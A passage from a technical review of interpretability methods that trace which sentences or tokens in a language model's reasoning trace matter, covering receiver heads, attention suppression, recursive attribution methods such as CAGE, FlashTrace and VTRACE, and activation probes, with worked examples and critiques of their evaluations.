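Attention weights take much less compute to obtain than rollouts, because every forward pass computes them anyway. In a fixed text, attention is also the only way one position can affect another. Bogdan and colleagues therefore tried two methods based on attention. One finds the sentences that later sentences attend to most, and the other blocks attention to a sentence and measures what changes.

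### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues average the attention weights between tokens into a table with a row and a column for every sentence. If sentence 30 has 12 tokens and sentence 5 has 10, the entry for that pair is the mean of 120 weights. The head's score for sentence 5 is the mean of the entries that pair it with sentences at least four later. They leave out closer sentences because neighbours tend to attend to each other.

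Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others favour a handful of sentences. Kurtosis measures this. If x is the score of a sentence and m is the mean score, then

kurtosis = mean of (x − m)⁴ / [mean of (x − m)²]²

Two heads that each score ten sentences with a mean of 2 can have very different kurtosis. Suppose the first head gives five sentences a score of 1 and five a score of 3. Every deviation from the mean has size 1, so the kurtosis is 1. The second gives nine sentences a score of 1 and the tenth a score of 11. The mean squared deviation is 9 and the mean fourth power of the deviations is 657, so the kurtosis is 657/81, or about 8.1. Multiplying all of a head's scores by the same number does not change its kurtosis, so a head can rank high even if it sends very little attention to distant sentences overall.

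Receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis, averaged over the 20 traces. Kurtosis scores from half of the problems correlated at r = 0.67 with scores from the other half, so a head's tendency to concentrate its attention is largely consistent across problems. The top 16 heads also tend to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. The average for randomly chosen heads is 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

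Receiver heads attend most to sentences that make plans, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and least to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making a model's traces less useful for training other models, applied the method to a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and reported that many of the influential sentences were about planning or self-reflection.

This only partly matches counterfactual importance, which is also high for plans and uncertainty but fairly low for self-checking. Perhaps later sentences refer back to the start of a check even though most checks confirm what the model already had.

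A sentence's position also affects its score. The attention weights at each token sum to one, and late in a trace they are spread over more sentences, which lowers the scores of later sentences. But later sentences are also closer on average to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these effects should cancel out. They found no sign that position invalidates their results, but their only correction is to leave out the nearest sentences. Since self-checks tend to come in the second half of a trace, comparisons between sentence types may still partly reflect position.

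### Removing receiver heads

To find out whether the model needs its receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues switched off the top 128, 256 or 512 of its 1,920 heads. They ran the model 16 times on each of 32 maths problems and compared the results with those from switching off other heads in the same layers. Accuracy with all heads working was 64.1%.

Turning off 128 heads, whether receiver heads or others, made no significant difference to accuracy. With 256 heads off, accuracy was 48.8% when they were receiver heads and 52.7% when they were others, a gap well within the margin of error. With 512 off, accuracy was 27.7% and 37.3% respectively, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.02).

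Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads in the same layers, but the effect appears only once more than a quarter of the model's heads have been removed. The experiment also doesn't show that they matter because they attend to important sentences. An informal follow-up removed 20 receiver heads and resampled a trace for one problem. Plans became more important and calculations less so, but with only 12 rollouts, the standard error on an accuracy of 50% is 14 percentage points.

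Evidence that training a model to reason strengthens receiver heads is mixed. On the same traces, the top heads in the reasoning model gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the top heads in the Qwen-14B base model did. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no such difference from its base model.

### Suppressing attention to one sentence

Receiver-head scores show which sentences get attention but not how that attention affects later text. In the second method, attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues block attention from all later tokens to a chosen sentence, in every head and layer. They then rerun the model on the same text and measure the KL divergence between its original and new predictions for each later token. The effect on a later sentence is the mean of the log divergences over its tokens.

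Attention suppression takes one extra forward pass per sentence. For an average trace, the model processes about 600,000 tokens, compared with the 30 million it must generate for resampling.

Suppression keeps the written text fixed, whereas resampling lets the model write something else. The difference matters for sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, the plan to convert the number to decimal. If resampling produces a different sentence, the model often never does the conversion. If suppression hides sentence 13, the finished conversion is still in the text, and the model can probably still use it to predict "19 bits". Sentence 13 could therefore have a large total effect on the answer but a small direct effect.

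Bogdan and colleagues describe suppression as a way to isolate direct effects. It does exclude effects that pass through changes in the text, since the text stays fixed. But every later position loses access to the suppressed sentence, so activations in the sentences between it and the one under study can still change. If sentence 12 affects sentence 66 through activations at sentence 43, suppression counts that as an effect of sentence 12 on sentence 66. Blocking attention only from sentence 66 to sentence 12 would come closer to measuring a strictly direct effect.

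In the base-16 trace, some of the strongest links follow a recognisable line of reasoning. Sentence 12, where the model doubts its answer of 20, affects sentence 43, where it gets the new result of 19. Sentence 43 affects sentence 65, "So, why is there a difference?" Sentence 12 also affects sentence 66, where the model attributes the difference to leading zeros. Another set of links runs from sentence 32, where the model completes the decimal value, to sentence 46, where it decides to check its calculations, and to sentence 59, where it accepts them.

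Bogdan and colleagues call the first pattern a tentative circuit. Their caution seems right, because the 74 sentences form 2,701 pairs, and someone who knows the trace could probably build a plausible story from the strongest ones. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 may also exist simply because both mention leading zeros.

A more general objection is that suppression makes the model process text that refers to a sentence it can't read, which rarely if ever happens in training. This disruption may cause some of the change in its predictions, and hiding a heavily attended sentence probably disrupts the model more.

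In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on short prompts by cutting the strongest attention links leading to the answer. On a copying task, this lowered the correct token's logit by 4.42, while cutting the same number of random links lowered it by 0.09. But Manvi and Tajreen point out that the strong links carried far more attention, so part of the gap reflects how much attention they removed. For reasoning traces, a fairer control would block the same amount of attention to sentences that shouldn't matter.

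### How well attention agrees with resampling

Suppression scores for pairs of sentences had an average rank correlation of ρ = 0.20 with resampling scores for the same pairs. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, and it was higher, at 0.34, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. A sentence's receiver-head score correlated with its average effect on distant later sentences, at 0.22 when the effect was measured by resampling and 0.19 when it was measured by suppression.

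These correlations are weak, but noise in the resampling scores lowers them. If only a quarter of the variance in those scores were real, a correlation of 0.20 would correspond to roughly 0.40 with noise-free scores. The difference between direct and total effects should also lower the correlations, but less so for nearby sentences, which have little text between them to carry indirect effects. The rise to 0.34 is consistent with this, though distance could also produce some of the agreement if both methods tend to give closer pairs higher scores.

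Attention can't replace resampling when the aim is to find the few sentences that changed the answer, but it could help decide where to resample first. Receiver-head scores take especially little compute, since one forward pass over a trace scores all its sentences.

### Information flow between steps

An attention weight can be large even if the information it carries makes no difference. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, try to correct for this by weighting attention with a gradient. For a written token with probability p, the loss is L = −ln p, and the influence of an earlier token through an attention weight A is

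I = |A · ∂L/∂A|

An attention weight's influence, I, is zero if changing the weight would not change the probability of the written token. Step-Saliency is I averaged over the heads in each layer, rescaled, and pooled into a table of steps, in much the same way that Bogdan and colleagues treat raw attention.

Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts. In the early layers of incorrect traces, the influence came mostly from the current step and its neighbours, with little from the question. In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster than in correct traces, and the final summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. If the incorrect traces were longer, as they often are, length may explain some of these differences.

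They then tried to repair both patterns while the model was generating. In early layers, they raised attention to the question or earlier reasoning whenever it fell below a minimum. In late layers, they added an average of the previous step's value vectors at the start of each new step. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, this raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-32B from 54.9% to 66.7%. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. Averaged over both years, accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 65.0% when the model used the same extra compute to write longer answers.

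The gains are hard to explain by extra compute alone, and the repair worked better when applied to only the first and last quarters of the layers than when applied to more layers. Still, more attention to the question might help a model even if too little attention hadn't caused the original errors. Xu and colleagues call the causal link suggestive.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, follow attention over several steps at once. Their method, FlowTracer, treats each token as a node and the average attention W(i→k) from token k back to token i as the capacity to pass information from i to k. It then keeps only what can reach the answer. Each token gets a value

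h(i) = Σ W(i→k) · h(k)

with h fixed at 1 at the answer, and each link gets a new weight, W(i→k) · h(k) / h(i). Suppose a fact in the question passes 0.6 to an idea that the model later drops and 0.2 to a calculation, and that only the calculation leads to the answer. The dropped idea has h = 0, so the whole of the fact's flow now goes through the calculation. A token's importance depends on how much flow from the question to the answer passes through it.

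Dong and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Qwen3-4B-Base. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and let the model generate again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the highest-flow tokens, 29.5% with random tokens and 14.9% with the lowest-flow tokens. High-flow tokens probably receive more attention in total, so Manvi and Tajreen's caveat may apply here too.

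Many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names. When Dong and colleagues trained a model with extra weight on high-flow tokens, average accuracy on maths tests rose from 37.1% to 39.4%. Putting the extra weight only on delimiters such as punctuation gave 38.8%, most of the gain. A full stop contains no reasoning, so attention heads may collect information from the preceding text at these positions. A sentence could then get a high attention score because of what the model stored at its last token, including information from earlier sentences.

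*ATTNPO* (2026) starts from the idea that some heads attend to essential steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its final answer. It excludes harder problems from the search for these heads, because exploratory steps in those problems can look redundant but still contribute to the solution.

### Why a head attends to a sentence

These methods measure attention but don't explain why a head attends to one sentence and not another. Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns have the same gap. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) names this gap as the core remaining problem in understanding attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with QK attributions, named after the "query" and "key" vectors that determine where a head attends.

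Before the softmax, a head gives each earlier position a score. Let q be the residual stream vector at the current position and k the one at the earlier position. Leaving aside scaling and position information, the score is

s = qᵀ W k

where the matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. Kamath and colleagues break both vectors into features, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild the residual stream from a small number of active features. If q is the sum of features uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and k is the sum of features vⱼ with activations bⱼ, then

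s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. Each product is the contribution of one pair of features. Suppose a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and uᵀWv is 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the score, which multiplies that position's attention relative to any other by e³, or about 20.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the original attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't show why the heads attended to the earlier "Sally". QK attributions show two overlapping searches, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

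The same analysis could explain why a receiver head attends from sentence 65 of the base-16 trace to sentence 43. The largest pairs might match a feature for conflicting results with a feature for a newly computed answer. They might instead involve generic features, such as one for the ends of sentences, in which case the attention would be little help in understanding the reasoning.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases of a meaningful match and a misleading one. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Receiver heads might work in a similar way. Another head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had written features for Zambia at that position, which can't be seen from the tokens alone.

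### The number of feature pairs

The amount of computation grows with the number of active features on each side. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 289 and 452 active features per token for two designs of cross-layer transcoder. The autoencoders for QK attributions may have different counts, but with 300 features on each side, a single attention score involves 90,000 feature pairs. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces average 29 tokens, and two sentences of that length have 841 token pairs. That makes about 76 million feature pairs for one head, or 1.2 billion for 16 receiver heads.

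Luger and colleagues built a tool that calculates QK attributions in real time for any two tokens, using a dictionary of 10 million features. Interpreting the attributions is harder, even after sorting them by size. Kamath and colleagues narrow down which attributions to examine by calculating how much each head contributes to each edge in an attribution graph, an approach they call "somewhat brute force". One then needs QK attributions only for the heads that matter to the prediction. They use residual-stream features at every layer because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially when an edge skips layers, but attributions through the MLP layers are then no longer linear.

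A large score also doesn't guarantee much attention, because the softmax weighs each position's score against all the others. To explain why a head attends to sentence 43, a researcher has to know why it doesn't attend to sentence 44 or any other sentence. The difference between two scores is again a sum over pairs of features, so a researcher can make any one comparison. But a trace of 4,208 tokens allows thousands of comparisons, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones. Luger and colleagues add that researchers have done little work on heads that often attend over long distances, as receiver heads do.

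Some newer methods reduce how much researchers have to read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits a head's query-key space into interpretable low-rank components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features as nodes.

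Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo further until it used only 0.44% of its attention links, with little loss in prediction quality. Far fewer heads then contribute to each edge in an attribution graph. But the result is a different model, and the further training used sequences of 512 tokens, about an eighth as long as an average trace in "Thought Anchors".

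## CAGE, FlashTrace and AttriCoT: passing attribution back through generated tokens

Attention scores link one sentence of a trace to another. Recursive attribution aims to follow many such links in a row, from the answer back to the prompt. It attributes the answer to earlier text, attributes the generated part of that text to whatever preceded it, and repeats until only the prompt is left. The nodes are tokens, sentences or conversation turns instead of features, so the links can run from one piece of written text to the next, which feature-level graphs don't allow.

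### Credit absorption

Most attribution methods explain a single prediction. When applied to the last line of a trace, they tend to attribute nearly all of it to the lines just above, because those lines contain the intermediate results, and the prompt appears to have little influence.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured attribution in Qwen3-8B on a puzzle that required following a value through a chain of variables (X₂ = X₁, X₃ = X₂ and so on) scattered through filler text. When the model reasoned in writing, its reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution for the answer, and over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. Of the relevant prompt tokens, 26% ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution when the model answered directly, but under 10% did when it reasoned first. These figures come from one example, so only the direction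 of the effect is informative.

Absorption is a problem when the answer draws directly on different prompt sentences from the ones that shaped the reasoning. If every prompt sentence lost the same proportion of its credit, their ranking would stay the same, and rescaling would restore the scores.

### Adding up the paths

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, p1 and p2, and the model writes two steps, r1 and r2, before its answer. Some attribution method has given each piece of generated text these shares of direct influence:

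| | from p1 | from p2 | from r1 | from r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| r2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

p1 and p2 each have a direct influence of 0.05 on the answer. But p1 also influences the answer through r1 (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), through r2 (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07), and through r1 and then r2 (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315), for a total of 0.615. Over half of that total comes from the path through both r1 and r2. The same sum for p2 is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.28 + 0.035 = 0.385.

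Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this sum into a general method called CAGE. (Their attribution graphs have sentences as nodes, so "token graph" is a safer name for them here.) They put the shares in a matrix A, with a row for each piece of text, and impose two conditions. A sentence can receive influence only from earlier text, and the shares in each generated sentence's row are non-negative and sum to one. The total influence along all paths is then

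Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum to prune feature graphs, with features in place of sentences. The series is finite because every path runs forward in time. Since each row sums to one, the credit that reaches the prompt also sums to one.

CAGE can take its raw scores from any method that explains single predictions. Walker and Ewetz tried five such methods. One replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how far the log probability of later text drops. Two others use gradients. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum. For each method, Walker and Ewetz compared the path totals with the direct scores alone, using Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

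One test inserted the line "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths word problems and counted how many of the real sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. Adding up paths raised this coverage by 40% on average. With the sentence-replacement scores on Qwen 3 4B, it rose from 0.19 to 0.44. With gradient-based scores, the changes were mostly small, and three of the 20 comparisons were slightly worse. Coverage is higher when credit is spread evenly, and adding up paths may spread it evenly whether or not the model relied on the sentences equally.

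Their other main test is to delete prompt sentences one by one, starting with those given the most credit, and track the probability of the original output. A good ranking should make this probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. CAGE beat the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%.

### Making recursion affordable

CAGE works with sentences partly to save computation. A token-level version would need a separate attribution for each of the thousands of tokens in a trace. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients, a standard gradient method, can take over ten hours to explain 5,000 generated tokens.

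Their own method, FlashTrace, treats a whole span of tokens as one target. It builds on earlier methods that measure how much a source contributes to a vector in the network. If y is the vector and z is the part that came from the source, the score is

max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. With y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), removing z shrinks the size of the vector from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. A contribution that works against y, such as (−1, 0), scores zero.

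To explain a span, FlashTrace adds up the vectors of its tokens and scores each source against the total. Attention makes this cheap. A head sends token i the vector αᵢⱼ · vⱼ from source j, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ depends only on the source. For the whole span,

Σᵢ αᵢⱼ · vⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

so the software can add up the weights, which are single numbers, and handle each long vector once. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for IFR (Information Flow Routes), the fastest of the other methods at that length. Pan and colleagues put the speed-up at more than 130 times. The advantage depends on a long target. On questions with 2,048 tokens of context and short answers, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds and IFR 5.1.

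The first pass assigns credit for the answer to earlier tokens, including the reasoning tokens. The second pass assigns credit for the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the credit it received in the first pass, and the software scales the result by the share of first-pass credit that the reasoning received. More passes can follow, but Pan and colleagues use only one recursive pass, or hop, in their main experiments.

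In the example with r1 and r2, one hop is not enough. It includes paths of one or two links, which give p1 a score of 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.30 and p2 a score of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.35, and leave 0.35 of the credit on r1. The wrong sentence comes out ahead. A second hop passes the remaining credit to the prompt and gives the full totals of 0.615 and 0.385. (FlashTrace scores vectors instead of multiplying shares, so its real results would differ somewhat.)

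On the variable puzzles, FlashTrace placed far more of the relevant tokens in the top tenth than other methods did. With six variables in the chain, it placed 66% of them there, compared with 20% for the next-best method. When the model only had to retrieve two numbers from the text, the figures were 48% and 47%. This fits the idea that tracing through intermediate text helps most when there are many intermediate steps. However, FlashTrace differs from the other methods in more than its recursion, and Pan and colleagues don't report these figures with recursion switched off.

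Pan and colleagues report deletion tests with different numbers of hops on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.127 with no recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three. In a variant of the test that also checks whether the size of each attribution score matches its effect, one hop improved the result only from 0.209 to 0.205. Pan and colleagues write that recursion "significantly improves faithfulness", but these differences are too small to support that.

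Treating a span as one target also reduces accuracy somewhat. On the same questions, running the recursion separately for every reasoning token gave an area of 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds per question instead of 0.7. Pan and colleagues warn that FlashTrace spreads credit thinly when many tokens each contribute a little evidence, and that formatting tokens can receive too much credit. In such cases, they advise treating its output as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

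### Keeping the negative effects

CAGE and FlashTrace both discard negative influence. AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keeps it. The method divides the prompt and response into units, such as sentences, and models the log probability of each written unit as a linear function of which earlier units are present:

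mean log probability of unit t = γₜ + Σ βₛₜ · (1 if unit s is present, 0 if not)

The sum runs over all earlier units, including those in the prompt. Each β is the importance of an earlier unit for a later one, and γ is the predicted log probability with no earlier text. To estimate the coefficients, the software removes one unit at a time, runs the model on what remains, records the new log probability of every later unit and fits the equations by regression. This takes one forward pass per unit and generates no new text.

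Suppose a step has a mean log probability of −0.5 per token. Without sentence A it falls to −0.8, and without sentence B it rises to −0.4. A's coefficient is therefore 0.3, and B's is −0.1 because B made the step less likely.

With a single removal per unit and no regularisation, the regression has as many distinct observations as coefficients. Each coefficient equals the drop caused by one removal, so the structural equations add nothing to an ordinary leave-one-out test. The equations could help with overdetermination, which also affects resampling, if the software removed redundant units together. Wei and colleagues tested a version that also removes as many random pairs as there are units, and it improved the results by about 1% at most. A trace with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so a sample of 100 has a 2% chance of including a particular redundant pair.

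Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five sets of questions. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units in order of importance and measured how far the log probability of the target unit fell. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the total fall was 3% to 19% larger than with the better variant of Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-masking method. On logic puzzles the difference was under 4%, and for one model the masking method did slightly better. The test favours AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT fits, whereas the masking method measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens.

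The two quantities can give different results. Suppose the written token has a probability of 50%, a second token has 40% and a third has 10%, and changing an earlier sentence swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.42, but the log probability of the written token hasn't changed, so AttriCoT would give the sentence no importance at that point.

The scores also suggest that the average influence of a prompt unit, relative to all earlier units, starts high, declines, and then rises again to a peak somewhere between the middle of the response and four-fifths of the way through. The peak comes later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues think the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, and plan to investigate this further.

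AttriCoT scores pairs of units but doesn't add up effects along paths. Its coefficient matrix could be multiplied to do this, but the result would not mean much, because the coefficients measure different things. The link from a unit p to a later unit r is a change in the log probability of r, whereas the link from r to the answer is the effect of having r in the text. Connecting them would require knowing how likely the model is to write some version of r without p. A drop of 0.3 in log probability per token makes an exact 20-token sentence about 400 times less likely, but the model might still write the same thing in other words.

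### Conversations with tools, and images

An agent's claim to a customer may rest on its own earlier summary of a database result, which it looked up using an ID that the customer typed much earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such chains turn by turn. Its software starts from a phrase in the agent's reply, scores every sentence in the earlier turns, keeps the three highest-scoring turns and repeats the process for any of those that the agent wrote. It stops at turns from the user or the system prompt. The model did not write the tool outputs, so the software links each one directly to the turn in which the agent called the tool.

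In one conversation, an airline agent promises that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The direct scores point to the previous turn, a cancellation record that doesn't mention insurance. The recursive trace leads to the turn where the agent decided the customer was eligible, and from there to the health reason the customer gave and the ID used to look up the booking.

Tang and colleagues call the failure of the direct scores "provenance collapse". They built a test set of 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations, each with a reference graph of the turns it depends on. On TauBench, the harder of the test set's two parts, recursion raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87% across four models and two attention-based scorers.

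Part of the improvement in the graphs comes from the choice of baseline, which is the same software stopped after one hop. The baseline can't draw links between earlier turns, and the reference paths in TauBench average about seven links. It could still find the original source, since in principle one hop can link directly to it.

The greater concern is what the reference graphs represent. Language models wrote them by reading the transcripts, and people checked or settled only a small sample. A scorer that compares only the wording of sentences, without looking inside any model, improved from 40% to 77% of sources when the researchers made it recursive, although it recovered the links between turns poorly. In the main TauBench results, GPT-4.1 had written the agent's turns, while the attention weights came from other, smaller models. These results show that recursion is good at recovering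 where information in a transcript came from, but they contain no evidence about what caused GPT-4.1 to write it. (Recursion helped about as much in a smaller test where the models traced conversations they had written themselves.)

For models that reason about images, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose VTRACE in *Tracing the Evidence*. VTRACE builds a table W of direct influence between tokens from attention and from what each token contributes to later ones, again keeping only positive values. It divides W by its largest entry and adds up all the paths:

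R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

γ sets how much long paths count, and changing it can change the ranking. In the r1/r2 example, without the division by the largest entry, γ = 1 gives the totals of 0.615 for p1 and 0.385 for p2. With γ = 0.5, p1 is still ahead, by 0.127 to 0.104. When γ is below about 0.18, the long path through both steps counts for so little that p2 overtakes p1.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a police officer's cap is the crucial evidence. The relevant image patch ranked 164th out of 176 by direct influence, 51st along the single strongest path and 2nd when all paths were counted. The method also rescales the scores of image and text tokens against each other, according to how much the probability of the response falls when the image or the text is hidden. Without this rescaling, option letters and punctuation tend to outrank the image. In deletion tests on image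 and text tokens together, VTRACE's average area was 18% smaller than that of the best competing method.

### Where multiplying shares goes wrong

Adding up paths assumes that influence passes through a step in fixed proportions. But a sentence can contain several facts, and the answer may use only one. Suppose r1 reads "Anna is 12 and Ben is 7" and draws equally on a prompt sentence about Anna and one about Ben. If the answer depends only on Ben's age, a sentence-level graph still gives the sentence about Anna half the credit for r1. Token-level methods can do better by giving more weight to "7" than to "12". Tokengeist is more prone to this error than CAGE because, after the first hop, it computes attribution for whole turns.

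Discarding negative scores causes a different error. A prompt sentence might make one step more likely and another less likely, with both steps supporting the answer equally. The two effects on the answer would cancel, but if the negative one is discarded, the sentence gets credit. When a model writes "Wait" despite a hint that discourages second thoughts, the hint should have a negative score for that word, but CAGE would record no influence.

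Walker and Ewetz defend the restriction on practical grounds. When they allowed negative scores and dropped the normalisation, some totals grew very large and others flipped sign. With Qwen 3 8B and the sentence-replacement scores, the area in the deletion test, where lower is better, rose from 0.186 to 0.214. With scores that combined attention and gradients, keeping only positive scores but dropping the normalisation did slightly better than the full method (0.346 against 0.351). This conflicts with their claim that relaxing either condition consistently made results worse.

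Normalisation also makes CAGE attribute each step entirely to earlier text. If a step uses a date that the model learned in training, CAGE still divides all the credit for that step among the sentences in the context. A row with raw scores of 0.01 and 0.01 becomes 0.5 and 0.5, as does a row with scores of 5 and 5. The prompt's scores always add up to one, even if the prompt contributed almost nothing.

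A deeper limit is that all these scores explain only the text the model sampled, not what it might have sampled instead. In the earlier example of plans A and B, suppose a sentence in the prompt makes plan A more likely. If the model writes plan A and answers "yes", recursive attribution would give that sentence a lot of credit for the answer, even if plan B would have led to "yes" just as often.

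Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Recursive attribution is a reasonable way to find the source of a wrong figure in a report, since that means tracing the route the figure took in this transcript. But someone asking whether the answer would have changed without a certain sentence needs to know about the other plan. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the difference when they describe their scores as measuring how much information a source contributes rather than a direct causal effect.

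### Tests that keep the written text

The main tests for the five methods differ in what they remove and what they measure:

| Method | What the test removes | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Prompt sentences | Probability of the original output |
| FlashTrace | Prompt tokens | Probability of the written reasoning and answer |
| AttriCoT | Earlier units of the prompt or response | Log probability of one written unit |
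| Tokengeist | Nothing | Agreement with reference graphs |
| VTRACE | Image and text tokens | Average probability of the written response's tokens |

None of these tests lets the model generate a new response. The FlashTrace and VTRACE tests delete part of the prompt and add up the changes in the probability of each token in the original response, with the earlier tokens held fixed. They therefore leave out the path that recursive attribution is meant to restore, in which the prompt changes the reasoning and the changed reasoning leads to a different answer. A method could score well without recursion by adding up the prompt's effects on every response token. This may partly explain why extra hops made so little difference to FlashTrace.

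VTRACE did benefit from adding up paths. Without them, its average area in the deletion test for image and text tokens rose from 0.187 to 0.273, where lower is better. This need not conflict with the argument above. VTRACE takes its direct scores from attention between pairs of tokens, and adding up paths can capture information that reaches a later token through the activations at intermediate positions, even when the text is fixed. Scores based on removing a sentence already include this indirect influence, because each removal changes the activations everywhere after that point. If CAGE then adds up paths over such scores, it may count some of the influence twice.

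Deletion tests can still show whether a method has found the parts of the prompt that make the written response likely. This helps with shortening a prompt or locating evidence, and it is a fair test of the ranking when the response text is held fixed. A low area under the deletion curve doesn't establish that the method traced credit correctly through the reasoning, since two methods could rank the prompt sentences identically but assign different credit to every step in between.

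A more direct test would be to delete a prompt sentence, let the model write a new trace, and compare the change in its answers with the path totals. In the r1/r2 example, deleting p1 should change the answers more than deleting p2. Prompts are short, so this would require far fewer tokens than resampling a whole trace. A prompt with five sentences would need 600 rollouts, 100 for each deletion and 100 with the full prompt. At the average trace length in *Thought Anchors*, that is about 2.5 million tokens, compared with about 30 million for resampling from every sentence of one trace.

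## Can important steps be recognised without resampling?

Resampling every sentence of one trace takes tens of millions of generated tokens, which is too many for routine use. If a model's activations at a sentence indicate whether that sentence will matter, one forward pass would be enough. A human or machine reader might also pick out the important sentences from the text alone. Researchers tested both ideas in 2026, and activations predicted importance better than readers did, but the studies define importance differently, so their results are hard to combine.

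### Steps that a trace can do without

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the essential steps in a trace.

To get labels, they delete steps and check that the remaining ones meet two conditions. The remaining steps have to be sufficient, meaning that when forced to answer from them alone, the model is right in at least four of five tries. They also have to be attainable, meaning that the model might plausibly have written them. Otherwise a "trace" consisting only of the answer would pass. Attainability depends on perplexity (PPL), the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

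attainability = 1 − [PPL(remaining steps) − PPL(full trace)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace)]

Attainability must be at least 0.8. For example, it is exactly 0.8 when perplexity is 2 with the full trace, 12 with the bare answer and 4 with the remaining steps.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the software starts from the last step needed for the answer, adds the earlier steps with the most influence on it, then those with the most influence on them, and so on. Influence is the size of a gradient, which measures how much a later step's token probabilities respond to the earlier step's embeddings. The software labels steps outside this chain "removable". It then tries to delete the steps in the chain one at a time, starting with the least influential, and labels the ones it can't delete "important". The ones it does delete get no label.

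Important steps made up 17–30% of the text before the answer, depending on the model and the problems. Deleting steps in order of influence left a smaller set than deleting them in random order in nine of ten comparisons, but the average difference over all ten was only 2.5 percentage points. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read the trace and selected the steps to delete, the remaining set was larger than with random deletion every time.

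### What the probes could predict

For each step, the probe receives activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens. Half of the steps were removable, so guessing would give 50%. These are the accuracies on HARP, a collection of maths problems:

| Model | Step in context | Step alone | In context, labels from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 68.9% | 82.6% |
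| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6% | 56.7% | 82.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.6% | 70.5% | 80.9% |

Gemini scored at most 60%, even when it could read the whole trace. The probe did better using activations that depend only on the text up to the step in question. The last column is a check against circularity, since gradients helped produce the original labels. The probes did about as well with labels from random deletion, which uses no gradients.

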